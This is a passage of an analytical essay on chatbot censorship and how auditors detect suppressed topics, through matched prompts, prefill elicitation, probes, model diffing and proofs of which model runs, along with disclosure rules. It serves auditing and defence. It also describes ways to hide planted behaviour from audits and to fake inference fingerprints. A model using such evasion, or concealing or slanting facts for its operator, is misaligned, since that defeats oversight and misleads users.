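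Slanted answers also hide where their wording came from. A reader of the *People's Daily* knows whose newspaper it is, but a chatbot can repeat the same phrases in a neutral voice. Waight and colleagues cite several studies showing that language models can persuade people, and they worry that models will make state media more persuasive by disguising its source. The concern is reasonable, but those studies don't show how often users recognize that an official account is slanted.

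Missing knowledge might be the hardest form of censorship for users to recognise, because they expect chatbots to make mistakes. If Roberts's result carries over to chatbots, a user who takes a wrong answer for an ordinary error won't become more curious about the subject. The answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is one that a user could mistake for an ordinary error. But a censor would have to produce more believable errors than those in Qwen3-8B's answers about Pearl Harbor. Plausible ignorance about a single event is therefore a more theoretical than demonstrated advantage of topic suppression.

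### Comparing several models

Users can often get around suppression by putting the same question to several models. A user in London who gets a refusal from DeepSeek about Tiananmen can ask an American model and have an accurate answer in seconds. An operator cannot prevent this by suppressing the topic in its own model.

Comparing chatbots' answers is harder in China, which began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, as Pan and Xu note. Users there need a VPN to reach it, and judging by the students Chen and Yang studied, few may bother even when access is free. The chatbots available in China without a VPN fall under the same regulations, so two of them may leave out the same fact.

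Models from different countries can also share a slant. The American models that Waight and colleagues tested favoured China's government more in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The figure would be about 50% if language made no difference. These models are now old, and a more favourable answer isn't necessarily false. But someone who checks a Chinese model against an American one in Chinese may find more agreement than the facts justify. Asking in English as well would be a better check for anyone who can read the answers.

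The choice of the second model matters for refusals too. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country. A user who tried only Claude after a Chinese model had refused might conclude that such requests are generally off limits.

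Comparing a censored model's answer with another model's may not reveal the censorship, even when the answers differ. Chatbots disagree for many reasons, and a user who gets one right answer and one wrong one will often assume that the wrong one was an ordinary mistake. The user has learned the fact but still trusts the censored model on the next question. If the answers differ only in emphasis, the user has to decide which is fairer, and may settle on something in between.

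People compare answers mainly when they have a reason to doubt one. Someone asking about a massacre they have already heard of can easily check the answer, but someone who asks for a short biography of Gao Yu and gets one probably won't check it. Journalists and researchers who routinely compare models can warn other users, and outside China they can publish their findings. Inside China, such warnings would have to get past the same censors or spread by word of mouth, which didn't carry sensitive news very far even between roommates.

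## How an auditor could find a suppressed concept

An auditor's methods depend on whether they can only question the model or can also examine its weights or the running service. Most published tests used models that developers had censored in training or in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Nobody seems to have audited a public service for activation steering on a political subject, so the evidence about that case is indirect.

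### Matched questions

An auditor who can only ask questions needs something to compare the answers with. Frank's matched questions provide that comparison by pairing a question about Xinjiang with one about the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and a question about Tibet with one about Western Sahara. If a model discusses one grim subject frankly but refuses to discuss the other, the grimness doesn't explain the refusal.

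A pair is only useful if both questions are equally easy to answer. Frank put all 64 questions to a Gemini model, which answered them all neutrally, so the wording alone doesn't force a refusal. Frank still dropped three pairs about COVID and censorship because something other than politics could explain a difference in the answers. In each of the remaining 29 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the sensitive question but not its counterpart.

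Comparing languages needs the same care. Frank's Chinese questions were all accusatory or provocative, while the English ones also included neutral and mildly pointed versions. A model that refuses more often in Chinese could therefore be responding to the tone. Tone can't explain the results for GLM-Z1, which answered even the most provocative English questions.

Auditors can also compare how different services answer the same question. When China Media Project asked about the trial of the journalists Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing, DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 refused to answer, while Baidu's Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao gave detailed answers. Most of the chatbots gave no information about a driver who had hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province. This result is harder to interpret because some of the models may have finished training before the attack.

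### How many questions are enough

Suppose a service suppresses its answers to 10% of prompts about a subject. An auditor who sends n independent prompts about that subject has a 0.9ⁿ chance of seeing no suppression. This chance is 5.2% for 28 prompts and 4.7% for 29, so the auditor needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the suppression at least once.

The auditor needs 299 prompts if a service suppresses 1% of answers, and 2,995 if it suppresses 0.1%. Dividing three by the rate gives about the right number. Conversely, an auditor who finds no suppression in 300 prompts can be fairly confident that the rate for prompts of that kind is below 1%.

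Measuring the rate takes more prompts than finding one case, which is why Frank's first screen, with eight questions per set, was so unreliable. If the true rate is 25%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with eight prompts, 15 with 32 and 5 with 300.

These calculations assume independent prompts. Asking the same question 29 times measures how often the model suppresses that one answer, and asking 29 close paraphrases isn't much better. An auditor needs prompts that vary in the facts they ask about, their tone and the reason for asking.

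Prompts that never involve the suppressed subject won't reveal the suppression, however many an auditor uses. If one ordinary conversation in 100,000 mentions an event, an auditor must sample about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a related failure. Researchers used 1,000 real user prompts to compare a Gemma model that had a hidden assumption about gender with the original model. They found genuine differences between the models' answers but missed the assumption, because the assumption rarely affected answers to those prompts.

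### Searching for topics that nobody listed

Rager and colleagues built a program that gets a model to help list its forbidden topics. The program asks about "a sensitive topic" and supplies the start of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, followed by the number 1. The model then continues the list. The program keeps the first ten items, removes duplicates, and has the model write six requests about each new item. If the model refuses at least half of the time, the program counts the item as forbidden and starts another search from it.

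The researchers tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data covers 36 topics the model should refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of them according to the paper's table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the program added little on this model. On a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, however, direct questions did not reveal the political topics that the program found.

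The search detects refusals, so it would miss a subject on which the model always gives a slanted answer. It also requires a service that lets users write the start of a reply. A developer who knows about the method could train a model to resist it.

In the same DeepSeek model, an empty reasoning section can help an auditor decide which answers to read. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. Others were short harmless answers or long ones that followed the official line. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three, so the empty section is mainly a symptom of refusal.

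An auditor who has found a topic that a model may be censoring still has to learn what information the model suppresses. Researchers tested this in 2026 with an event that Moonshot's Kimi K2 had learned about but the auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not. The event was an attack on 11 November 2024, when Fan Weiqiu drove a car into people at a sports centre in the Chinese city of Zhuhai and killed 35 of them.

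The full task was too difficult, so the researchers split it in two. In one version, the agent knew only that something embarrassing to China had happened in Zhuhai. In the other, it knew there had been a car attack and had to find out who the attacker was and what had happened to him. Over five runs of each version, the agent did better when it already knew about the attack, but it struggled with both. Kimi mixed true details with denials, a wrong month and an invented stabbing, and the agent had no way to tell which parts were true.

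A human investigator had also been misled. After getting Kimi to describe the attack, he concluded that the model didn't know what had happened to Fan, but another agent later found that it did. Giving the auditing agent tools to inspect token probabilities and hidden states didn't improve its results, although the researchers spent little time on this.

Knowing the truth can also distort an audit. When the same agent questioned a Qwen model about Falun Gong, its reports were fairly accurate, but three of the five relied heavily on what the agent already knew instead of what Qwen had told it. A researcher who knew nothing about Falun Gong questioned another Qwen model and came away believing that Falun Gong was a small, violent group whose claims of persecution were exaggerated.

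### Asking the model to check its own answers

An auditor who doesn't know the facts can ask the censored model to check its own answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each of two censored Qwen models questions with its own answers, but presented the answers as another model's work. They then asked the model whether each answer was accurate, unbiased and direct. Both models separated truthful answers from untruthful ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored model that had supplied the facts for the test.

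How the researchers asked made a large difference. When they instead asked, in the same conversation, whether the last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements, Qwen3-32B gave more false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse, reporting errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

The researchers' main comparison excluded answers that were partly truthful by their measures. An auditor would also find these answers the hardest to judge. The results were broadly similar under a looser definition that included every answer. This is strong evidence that the models can often recognise their own false statements, at least when nobody has trained them to defend those statements. The method might have helped with the contradictory stories about Zhuhai, but nobody seems to have tried it on them.

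### Why AI judges find too much evasion

Large audits usually rely on another language model to label the answers. In Frank's check of 96 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 43 as politically evasive, and a human rater agreed with only 14 of those labels. The rater considered about half of the other 29 answers partly factual and most of the rest generic or accurate.

According to Frank, AI judges treat an incomplete answer to a political question as evasion. A censored answer and a merely poor one can leave out the same facts, so the judge has to infer why they are missing. The judges and the human rater agreed almost completely on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on answers about the Uyghurs. Some models that Frank considered using as judges refused to evaluate political answers at all.

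The rater called about 15 of the 96 answers evasive, so Gemini caught nearly all of the evasive ones. An auditor can use an AI judge to select answers for people to check, but shouldn't report its count as the amount of censorship. People should also read a sample of the answers the judge didn't flag. Matched questions correct only part of the bias, because the judge may flag answers about China more readily than answers about Kent State.

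### Checking which model a service runs

An auditor can put the same questions to the published copy of an open-weight model and to the hosted service. Even identical models will give somewhat different answers, because models generate text partly at random, so the auditor needs a statistical test. Suppose the published copy refuses 3 of 100 sensitive questions and the service refuses 20. If both were running the same model with the same settings, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 1,000 audits.

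This test can show that a service's answers differ from those of the published copy, but not what causes the difference. Compression caused it in Perplexity's case, but a system prompt, a filter or steering could have produced the same gap. An auditor also has to ask about the right subjects, because a service that steers its model only on questions about one event will match the published copy on everything else.

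### Probes and features

An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its hidden states while it answers. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe to detect false statements using 306 pairs of conversations on unrelated subjects. The model gave the same reply in both conversations of a pair, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probe therefore couldn't use the reply's wording to distinguish them.

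The probe also worked on answers about censored subjects. It did nearly as well as self-checking in Qwen3-VL-8B, though worse in Qwen3-32B, and it takes far less compute because the model doesn't have to write an assessment. The researchers chose the layer and training instructions partly by testing them on answers to ten questions about censored subjects, so an auditor without such answers might get worse results.

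A probe will also raise false alarms. The researchers set its threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it, so an auditor who screened a million of them would have about 10,000 false alarms to sort through.

The researchers had less success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that had helped others discover objectives planted in models. They trained one with about 65,000 features on ordinary web text and conversations. They then removed any example texts that mentioned sensitive Chinese subjects and had an automated system describe each feature from the remaining examples. Without this filtering, the descriptions might have given the auditor facts from the texts instead of from the model.

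A few features provided hints. For example, a question about protests by Falun Gong practitioners abroad activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which practitioners often do. But most features only reflected words already in the text.

### Comparing a model with its relatives

An auditor can also compare the internals of two models, which researchers call model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its features has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature:

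R = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

If the lengths are 3 and 1, R is 0.75. A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to model A, while 0.5 means the models share it equally. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and prevented the other model from using it.

One of the features reserved for Qwen represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it changed a refusal about Tiananmen into propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Steering Llama in the same way had almost no effect. The comparison also revealed a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, so an auditor can use the method to look for political slant in models from either country.

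The Party feature appeared in every training run, but narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared in only some. A feature for Falun Gong was easy to interpret, but steering it had no consistent effect. An auditor looking for one suppressed event might therefore need several runs and could still miss it.

Most of the features that the method assigned to a single model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Rager and colleagues' work had led the researchers to expect political features, which made those features easier to pick out. A better test of the method is a feature they hadn't expected, which controlled refusals over copyright in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

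The Party feature was added to Qwen, but an auditor looking for a deleted concept needs to find something missing. In principle, the concept should appear among the features found only in the model used for comparison. But Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that a feature exclusive to one model doesn't mean the other lacks the concept, because the other may represent it differently. They also make no claim about whether a feature came from deliberate training or from the data.

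Crosscoders can struggle to compare a model with its own earlier version, but an auditor who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) calculate the directions in which this difference changes each layer's output most. They then look for prompts whose hidden states extend unusually far along those directions. They applied this method to popular models from three developers, including Alibaba, and their findings included a previously undocumented emphasis on Chinese ideological content.

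*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give each possible next token. Further training can shift these probabilities slightly even on unrelated text, so the auditor may not need to guess the suppressed subject. This would help greatly with unlisted topics, but someone who wants to hide the change can prevent these shifts.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three kinds of comparison on models with planted behaviours. Penalising changes on ordinary text during training hid the behaviours from comparisons of hidden states and output probabilities. Rearranging a model's internal units hid them from comparisons of weights, so no method withstood both techniques.

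They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent discoveries turned up in the controls too, so the methods had detected the training material rather than the hidden behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar precaution for sparse autoencoders, which is to look for features that appear only when the new model processes the new training data. Without such checks, an auditor might mistake training on Chinese history for censorship of that history.

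### Traces of an edit

An auditor who has the original model can easily detect an ablation written into the weights. The edit changes every column of a weight matrix by some multiple of the removed direction v, so subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would reveal v in every layer.

Even without the original model, the auditor might notice that no layer adds anything along the direction v. It would be very unusual for every layer of an ordinary model to avoid the same direction. A little further training would make this pattern less clear, and compression might too.

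The auditor would then have the direction v but not know which concept it represents. If the original model is available, the auditor could run many texts through it and select those whose hidden states extend furthest along v. Those texts should indicate the suppressed subject. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested it on a politically censored model.

Unlearning changes the weights less neatly. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on three models that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, hazardous scientific knowledge or harmful content. It flagged 36% to 95% of prompts about the forgotten material, depending on the model, with few false alarms. Steering also recovered some of the hazardous knowledge. Without the earlier weights, detection ranged from perfect in some models to almost random in others.

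A model's uncertainty can also reveal unlearning. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses this to mark who owns a model. The owner picks questions that the model answers confidently, makes it unlearn those answers, and keeps a list of the questions. If a suspected copy also gives those answers an unusually low probability, it probably came from the owner's model. A censor's unlearning could leave the same kind of trace, but without such a list, an auditor would have to guess which questions to ask.

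### Inside the running service

Run-time steering doesn't change the published weights, but an auditor might notice its side effects from outside. In *Deep Noir* (2026), Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues steered small models to recognise spam and then tested them on 200 general-knowledge questions. One model's score fell by 9.5 percentage points and another's rose by 8.5, though the scores were close to what guessing would produce, so some of the changes may be noise. Stronger steering also made the models easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text they were classifying. Odd scores could give an auditor a reason to look further, but they aren't evidence of steering by themselves.

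An auditor with access to the operator's servers could look for steering directly, most simply by running the same text through the service and a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the hidden states layer by layer. The hidden states should match, except for small rounding differences, until the first steered layer. At that layer, ordinary activation steering would shift every token's hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. Ablation would also shift them along one direction, but by different amounts, because it removes more from hidden states that contain more of the concept.

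Conditional steering would show up only on prompts that trigger it, so the auditor would again have to test prompts on the right subjects. Reading the code that alters hidden states would avoid this problem, since the condition has to be stored somewhere. The condition may be a direction with no label, but the auditor can find out which texts match it. Logs of every time the condition was met would be even more useful, because the auditor could see which subjects and countries it affected in practice.

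However, the operator controls both the code and the logs, and could show the auditor a version of the service with less suppression than the public one. The auditor could make this harder to hide by comparing the inspected system's answers with those that ordinary users receive.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Methods that draw out hidden facts have nothing to find if the model no longer has them.

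| Method | Model hides what it knows | Developer removed the knowledge | Model never learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation, self-checking and probes for false statements | Can work | Fail if the removal was thorough | Fail |
| Comparison with the earlier weights | Can work | Can work | Fails, because the earlier version has the same gap |
| Comparison with other models' answers | Can work | Can reveal a gap | Can reveal a gap |

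Self-checking could be the most misleading of these. A model that has lost the facts may rate its own wrong answer as correct, and an auditor could take this as a sign that the answer is honest.

Comparing answers can reveal a gap, but small models have many gaps for ordinary reasons. The auditor should therefore check whether the model answers questions about the suspected event as well as it answers questions about events that received similar coverage. A model that can describe a dozen minor protests but not a famous one is suspicious. If models of similar size from other developers can describe the famous protest, the gap probably isn't there because the protest is hard to learn about.

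Even then, the answers alone wouldn't show whether the developer or state censors had removed the missing text.

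## What disclosure rules could reveal

An auditor could read a company's steering code and its letters from governments, but only if the company allowed it. A law or contract could force the company to disclose both. Existing rules mostly concern the posts platforms remove, how developers build models, or the software governments buy.

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a minister took bribes over a land sale, and the company behind a popular chatbot quietly suppresses the story. When a user asks about the minister, the chatbot describes a long career in public service and leaves out the bribes. The company could do this with a run-time steering rule, an edit to the weights or further training, and the user could not tell which it had used.

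### Counts of government demands

Since 2010, Google has published counts of government requests to remove material, and other large platforms have followed. Civil-society groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2021. Under the principles, companies should publish removal counts, notify users whose posts they remove, and offer an appeal. The 2021 version adds that companies should identify any state body behind a removal, unless the law forbids it, and that governments should publish their own demands.

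These norms assume that somebody wrote a post that was then removed. The chatbot never wrote the sentence about the bribes, so there is no author to notify. Counting requests would also miss the scale of the suppression, because a letter from the minister's office would count as one request even if it changed a million answers. If the company acted unprompted to please the minister, there would be no request to count. The use of a steering vector could therefore appear in a report only if a state had asked for the suppression, and even then the company could report the request without explaining how it complied.

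### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation on the training process and their main design choices, give it to regulators on request, and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts many free open-source models from the documentation duties.

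Further training that taught a model to avoid the minister's scandal arguably belongs in the technical documentation. But a vague sentence about adapting the model to local requirements might satisfy the rules, and regulators have to keep the documentation confidential. Run-time steering is even less likely to appear there, because the disclosure duties cover the model, and steering is part of the service around it.

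A company that edits someone else's model will rarely take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, it normally becomes a provider only if its change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³. Computing a direction from 256 prompts of 50 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly a billionth of that threshold. The threshold makes sense for deciding who has built a new model, but it is a poor measure of how much an edit can hide.

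Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter mainly provides a form for the documentation. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and singles out four risks, including harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also have to consider risks to fundamental rights, so a regulator could argue that a cover-up affecting a whole country belongs in the risk assessment. The code doesn't require a list of suppressed subjects.

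Users learn less than regulators do. The Act requires a chatbot's provider to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, but not to tell them which model it runs on. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues warn that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through such chatbots without knowing where they came from. The licences of Chinese open models don't oblige developers to name the model either. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, so this gap could affect many products.

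### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The United States has addressed hidden slant in the language models its government buys. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

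Hiding the minister's scandal would seem to break both requirements. But the order lets vendors show they are open about such judgements by disclosing a system prompt, a specification, test results or similar documents. It also directs the government to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements the order. Agencies must request some information from every vendor and may request more if they think they need it.

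| Information | Must agencies request it? | What it would show about the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Nothing, because it covers what users may do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Only what the developer chose to include |
| A way for users to report bad answers | Yes | Nothing until a user notices the gap |
| System prompts | No | The ban, if the prompt contains it |
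| Types of output that filters restrict | No | Perhaps a broad category |
| Changes made to comply with another government's regulation | No | The change, if such a regulation required it |
| Controls added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | No | A reseller's filter or steering rule |

A developer could steer its own model without having to disclose it under these items. Agencies can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, but the guidance doesn't mention changes to hidden states while a model runs. The question about regulations excludes US federal ones, so a vendor that hid the scandal to satisfy a federal official would have nothing to report there. Vendors make their disclosures to the agency, and the public may never see them.

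The guidance doesn't bind agencies that get a model under a free open-source licence, though it advises them to check such models first. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has already passed the requirements on to its contracting staff.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has since written its own contract clause, and the June 2026 draft came closer to covering steering. The draft listed ways to introduce slant, from the choice of training data to system prompts and "other configuration choices", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

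Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version dropped most of the language about ideological judgements. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026 and also requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours.

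If a contractor began suppressing the scandal halfway through a contract, it might have to report the change, although it could argue that one missing story isn't material. There would be no change to report if the suppression was there from the start.

A rule against hidden ideology can also encourage suppression. The executive order objects to incorporating concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and intersectionality into models. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation warns in its own *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) that federal tools may stop referring to such concepts unless users bring them up. A vendor could steer a model away from "systemic racism" to win a contract, which would be a clear case of topic suppression. The final GSA clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, so vendors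 may have to guess what it is looking for.

### What new duties would catch

Lawmakers could require operators to publish a register of the subjects they restrict. The company would then have to list the land sale or break the law. A false register would still hide the scandal, but it would give employees something definite to report and auditors something to check. The company could blame a gap in its training data, so auditors would have a stronger case if they also found a steering rule or an edit. The company could also write an entry that was true but too broad to be informative, such as "allegations about public figures". Keeping a detailed list is feasible, since Chinese services already maintain keyword libraries.

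The law could also require the company to notify users when it alters an answer. An output filter or a conditional steering rule makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to intervene, so the software could display a notice with each intervention. Users would then have a reason to look elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring platforms to give reasons to users whose posts they restrict.

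Notices work badly for edited weights, which contribute to every answer, including those unrelated to the suppressed concept. The company would have to display the notice permanently, and people would soon ignore it. Conditional steering applies only to some answers, so the notice could appear only on those. But the company would still have to separate political restrictions from routine safety measures, or people would overlook the political notices among the routine ones.

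Logs of run-time interventions would help auditors more than users. Each entry could record the time, country, rule and steering strength without storing the user's words. If the log showed that the company had applied one rule 40,000 times in the minister's country in the week before an election, and never anywhere else, the company would have trouble justifying it as a safety measure. Each entry can also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later deletion leaves a mismatch. A company could still run a rule without logging it. Edits to the weights need a separate record, with a fingerprint of each version of the model and a reason for each change.

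If companies had to publish state demands, the public could read a letter from a minister's office. A company could more easily leave a phone call out of its records, and it would have no demand to publish if its owner was a friend of the minister and acted without being asked. Governments could also be required to publish their demands, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend, and any demand that appeared in only one set of records would need an explanation.

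### Proving which model is running

All these duties are weaker if a company can show auditors one model and give the public another. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible with current methods. With such proof, users could tell whether they were getting the version outsiders had evaluated.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose recording compact fingerprints of a model's hidden states as it answers. The fingerprints tolerate small differences, such as those from rounding, but are meant to reveal unauthorised changes to the model. A checker can compare them with fingerprints from the audited model, and in the simplest case steering would cause a mismatch.

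A dishonest company might still get around this kind of check by having the steered model write the answer about the minister, running the finished text through the audited model, and submitting the fingerprints from the second run. The checker would then also have to judge whether the audited model was likely to have chosen those words. That is fairly easy for an unexpected apology but much harder for a fluent answer that leaves out one fact.

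Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a stricter method, FlashProve. The provider commits to a model in advance, then supplies a cryptographic proof that this model produced a given answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would therefore be very expensive, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 9.5% to the cost of computing the answers, even at the higher figure. Random checks would seldom include a question about the minister, so auditors would need to ask such questions themselves and demand proofs of the replies.

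A proof like this could expose a steering rule that the company added after the audit, if it covers the whole computation, including any hidden system prompt. It couldn't expose an edit that the company made before committing to the model, because the company could truthfully prove that its censored model wrote the censored answer.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone with an employee's access might find the minister's rule just by reading the code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this kind of access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR publishes its own findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

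METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can publish under such terms. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

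Those terms would suit some parts of a censorship audit, since METR could report that a company was suppressing political news without publishing the code. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and a secretly suppressed subject is non-public by definition. A company with the same right could leave METR's conclusion in the report but redact the minister's name.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal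 tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

Apollo Research tests for models that work against their developer. A chatbot that hides a minister's scandal is doing what its operator wants, so it could pass such a test. Transluce's work on deception is more relevant, but it examines the quality of OpenAI's tests, which may not cover politicians' scandals.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. Apollo Research did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator with that right could at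 least warn readers that nobody had looked for political suppression.

### When suppression could be justified

International human-rights law already has a test for restrictions on expression. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as the freedom to speak. A state may restrict these freedoms only through a law that people can find and understand (legality), for one of a few listed purposes (legitimate aim), and no further than that purpose requires (necessity and proportionality).

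A secret order to suppress the scandal fails the legality test, because users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. A published law can also fail if it is so vague that companies have to guess what it forbids. China's ban on content that harms the nation's image is a likely example.

The listed aims include national security, public order, public health, morals, and the rights and reputations of others. The last of these could cover the minister, and a politician sometimes has good reason to want a scandal suppressed. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. He had helped expose the bribery scheme. By late 2024, ChatGPT would stop mid-response when a user asked it to write his name.

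Preventing a false accusation is a legitimate aim, but blocking a person's name also blocks everything true about him and about anyone else with the same name. Correcting the false claim would have been more proportionate. The side effects of topic suppression matter legally for the same reason. A restriction that also confuses a model about neighbouring events, as Frank's intervention did in Qwen3-8B, is harder to defend than one that removes a single false statement. In the minister's case, the report was true and concerned a public official's conduct, so sparing the minister embarrassment wouldn't justify even a very precise edit.

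The Covenant binds states, not a chatbot company acting on its own initiative. However, the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect the same rights, and the Oversight Board applies the test to Meta's decisions. A chatbot company also has some freedom of expression, like a newspaper that decides not to print a story. A duty to disclose is therefore easier to justify than a ban on suppression, because the company can keep its editorial policy if it tells people what the policy is.

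### Objections

A public register could tell people where to find dangerous material, and a detailed list of forbidden chemical recipes might help someone make a weapon. But an entry such as "synthesis of nerve agents" gives away very little, and companies could show the details to an auditor in confidence. Anthropic gives a similar reason for relying on outside evaluators, saying that some safety information would help malicious actors if it were public. To avoid repeating a false accusation against a private person, the register could give the legal reason for a restriction and omit the claim. The minister's case is different because the subject itself is of public interest.

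Trained slant is harder to disclose because it may never have existed as a list. It can develop from the training text and from thousands of ratings of individual answers, so an honest company might have nothing to put in a register. Colville and colleagues found that versions of DeepSeek still gave guided answers even after other developers had modified them to remove its censorship. Companies can still publish other information, such as their instructions to raters and their results on matched questions. The US budget office's guidance already lets agencies ask vendors for tests with paired political prompts. Such tests could show that a chatbot omits one minister's bribery while mentioning bribery by others, but only if the prompts cover that minister.

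Some disclosure duties may also violate free-speech law. In 2024, a US appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A compulsory register of political subjects would face a similar challenge. A government has more freedom to set conditions on what it buys. A duty to state a plain fact, such as which base model an app uses, may also be easier to defend.

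A state that orders suppression can forbid the company to mention the order. In a similar conflict over secret demands for user data, the United States lets companies report the number of national-security orders they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. Some companies have regularly published a statement that they have received no secret orders, which they drop when one arrives. Either method could warn people that a government was interfering with a chatbot, but neither would reveal that the suppressed subject was the minister's land sale.

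Disclosure rules would do little for users in China, because a government that relies on censorship won't pass a law to expose it. Other countries could still apply such rules to Chinese services that operate there. Ablove and colleagues found that these services' filters also block questions from users abroad, so a notice rule in Taiwan, for example, would cover blocks that now look like plain apologies. A company facing conflicting laws in two countries might leave the smaller market. For apps built on downloaded models, lawmakers could require the developer to name the base model, which would cost almost nothing. A user in Berlin who learned that an app ran on Qwen could look up what researchers had found about it.

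## Whether interpretability research helps censors more than their critics

Researchers trying to understand models or make them safer developed and published most of the methods a censor would need to suppress a topic inside a model. Critics of censorship can read the same papers, but the research could still favour one side because the two sides have different access to the models people use.

### The case for concern

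The worry rests on four premises:

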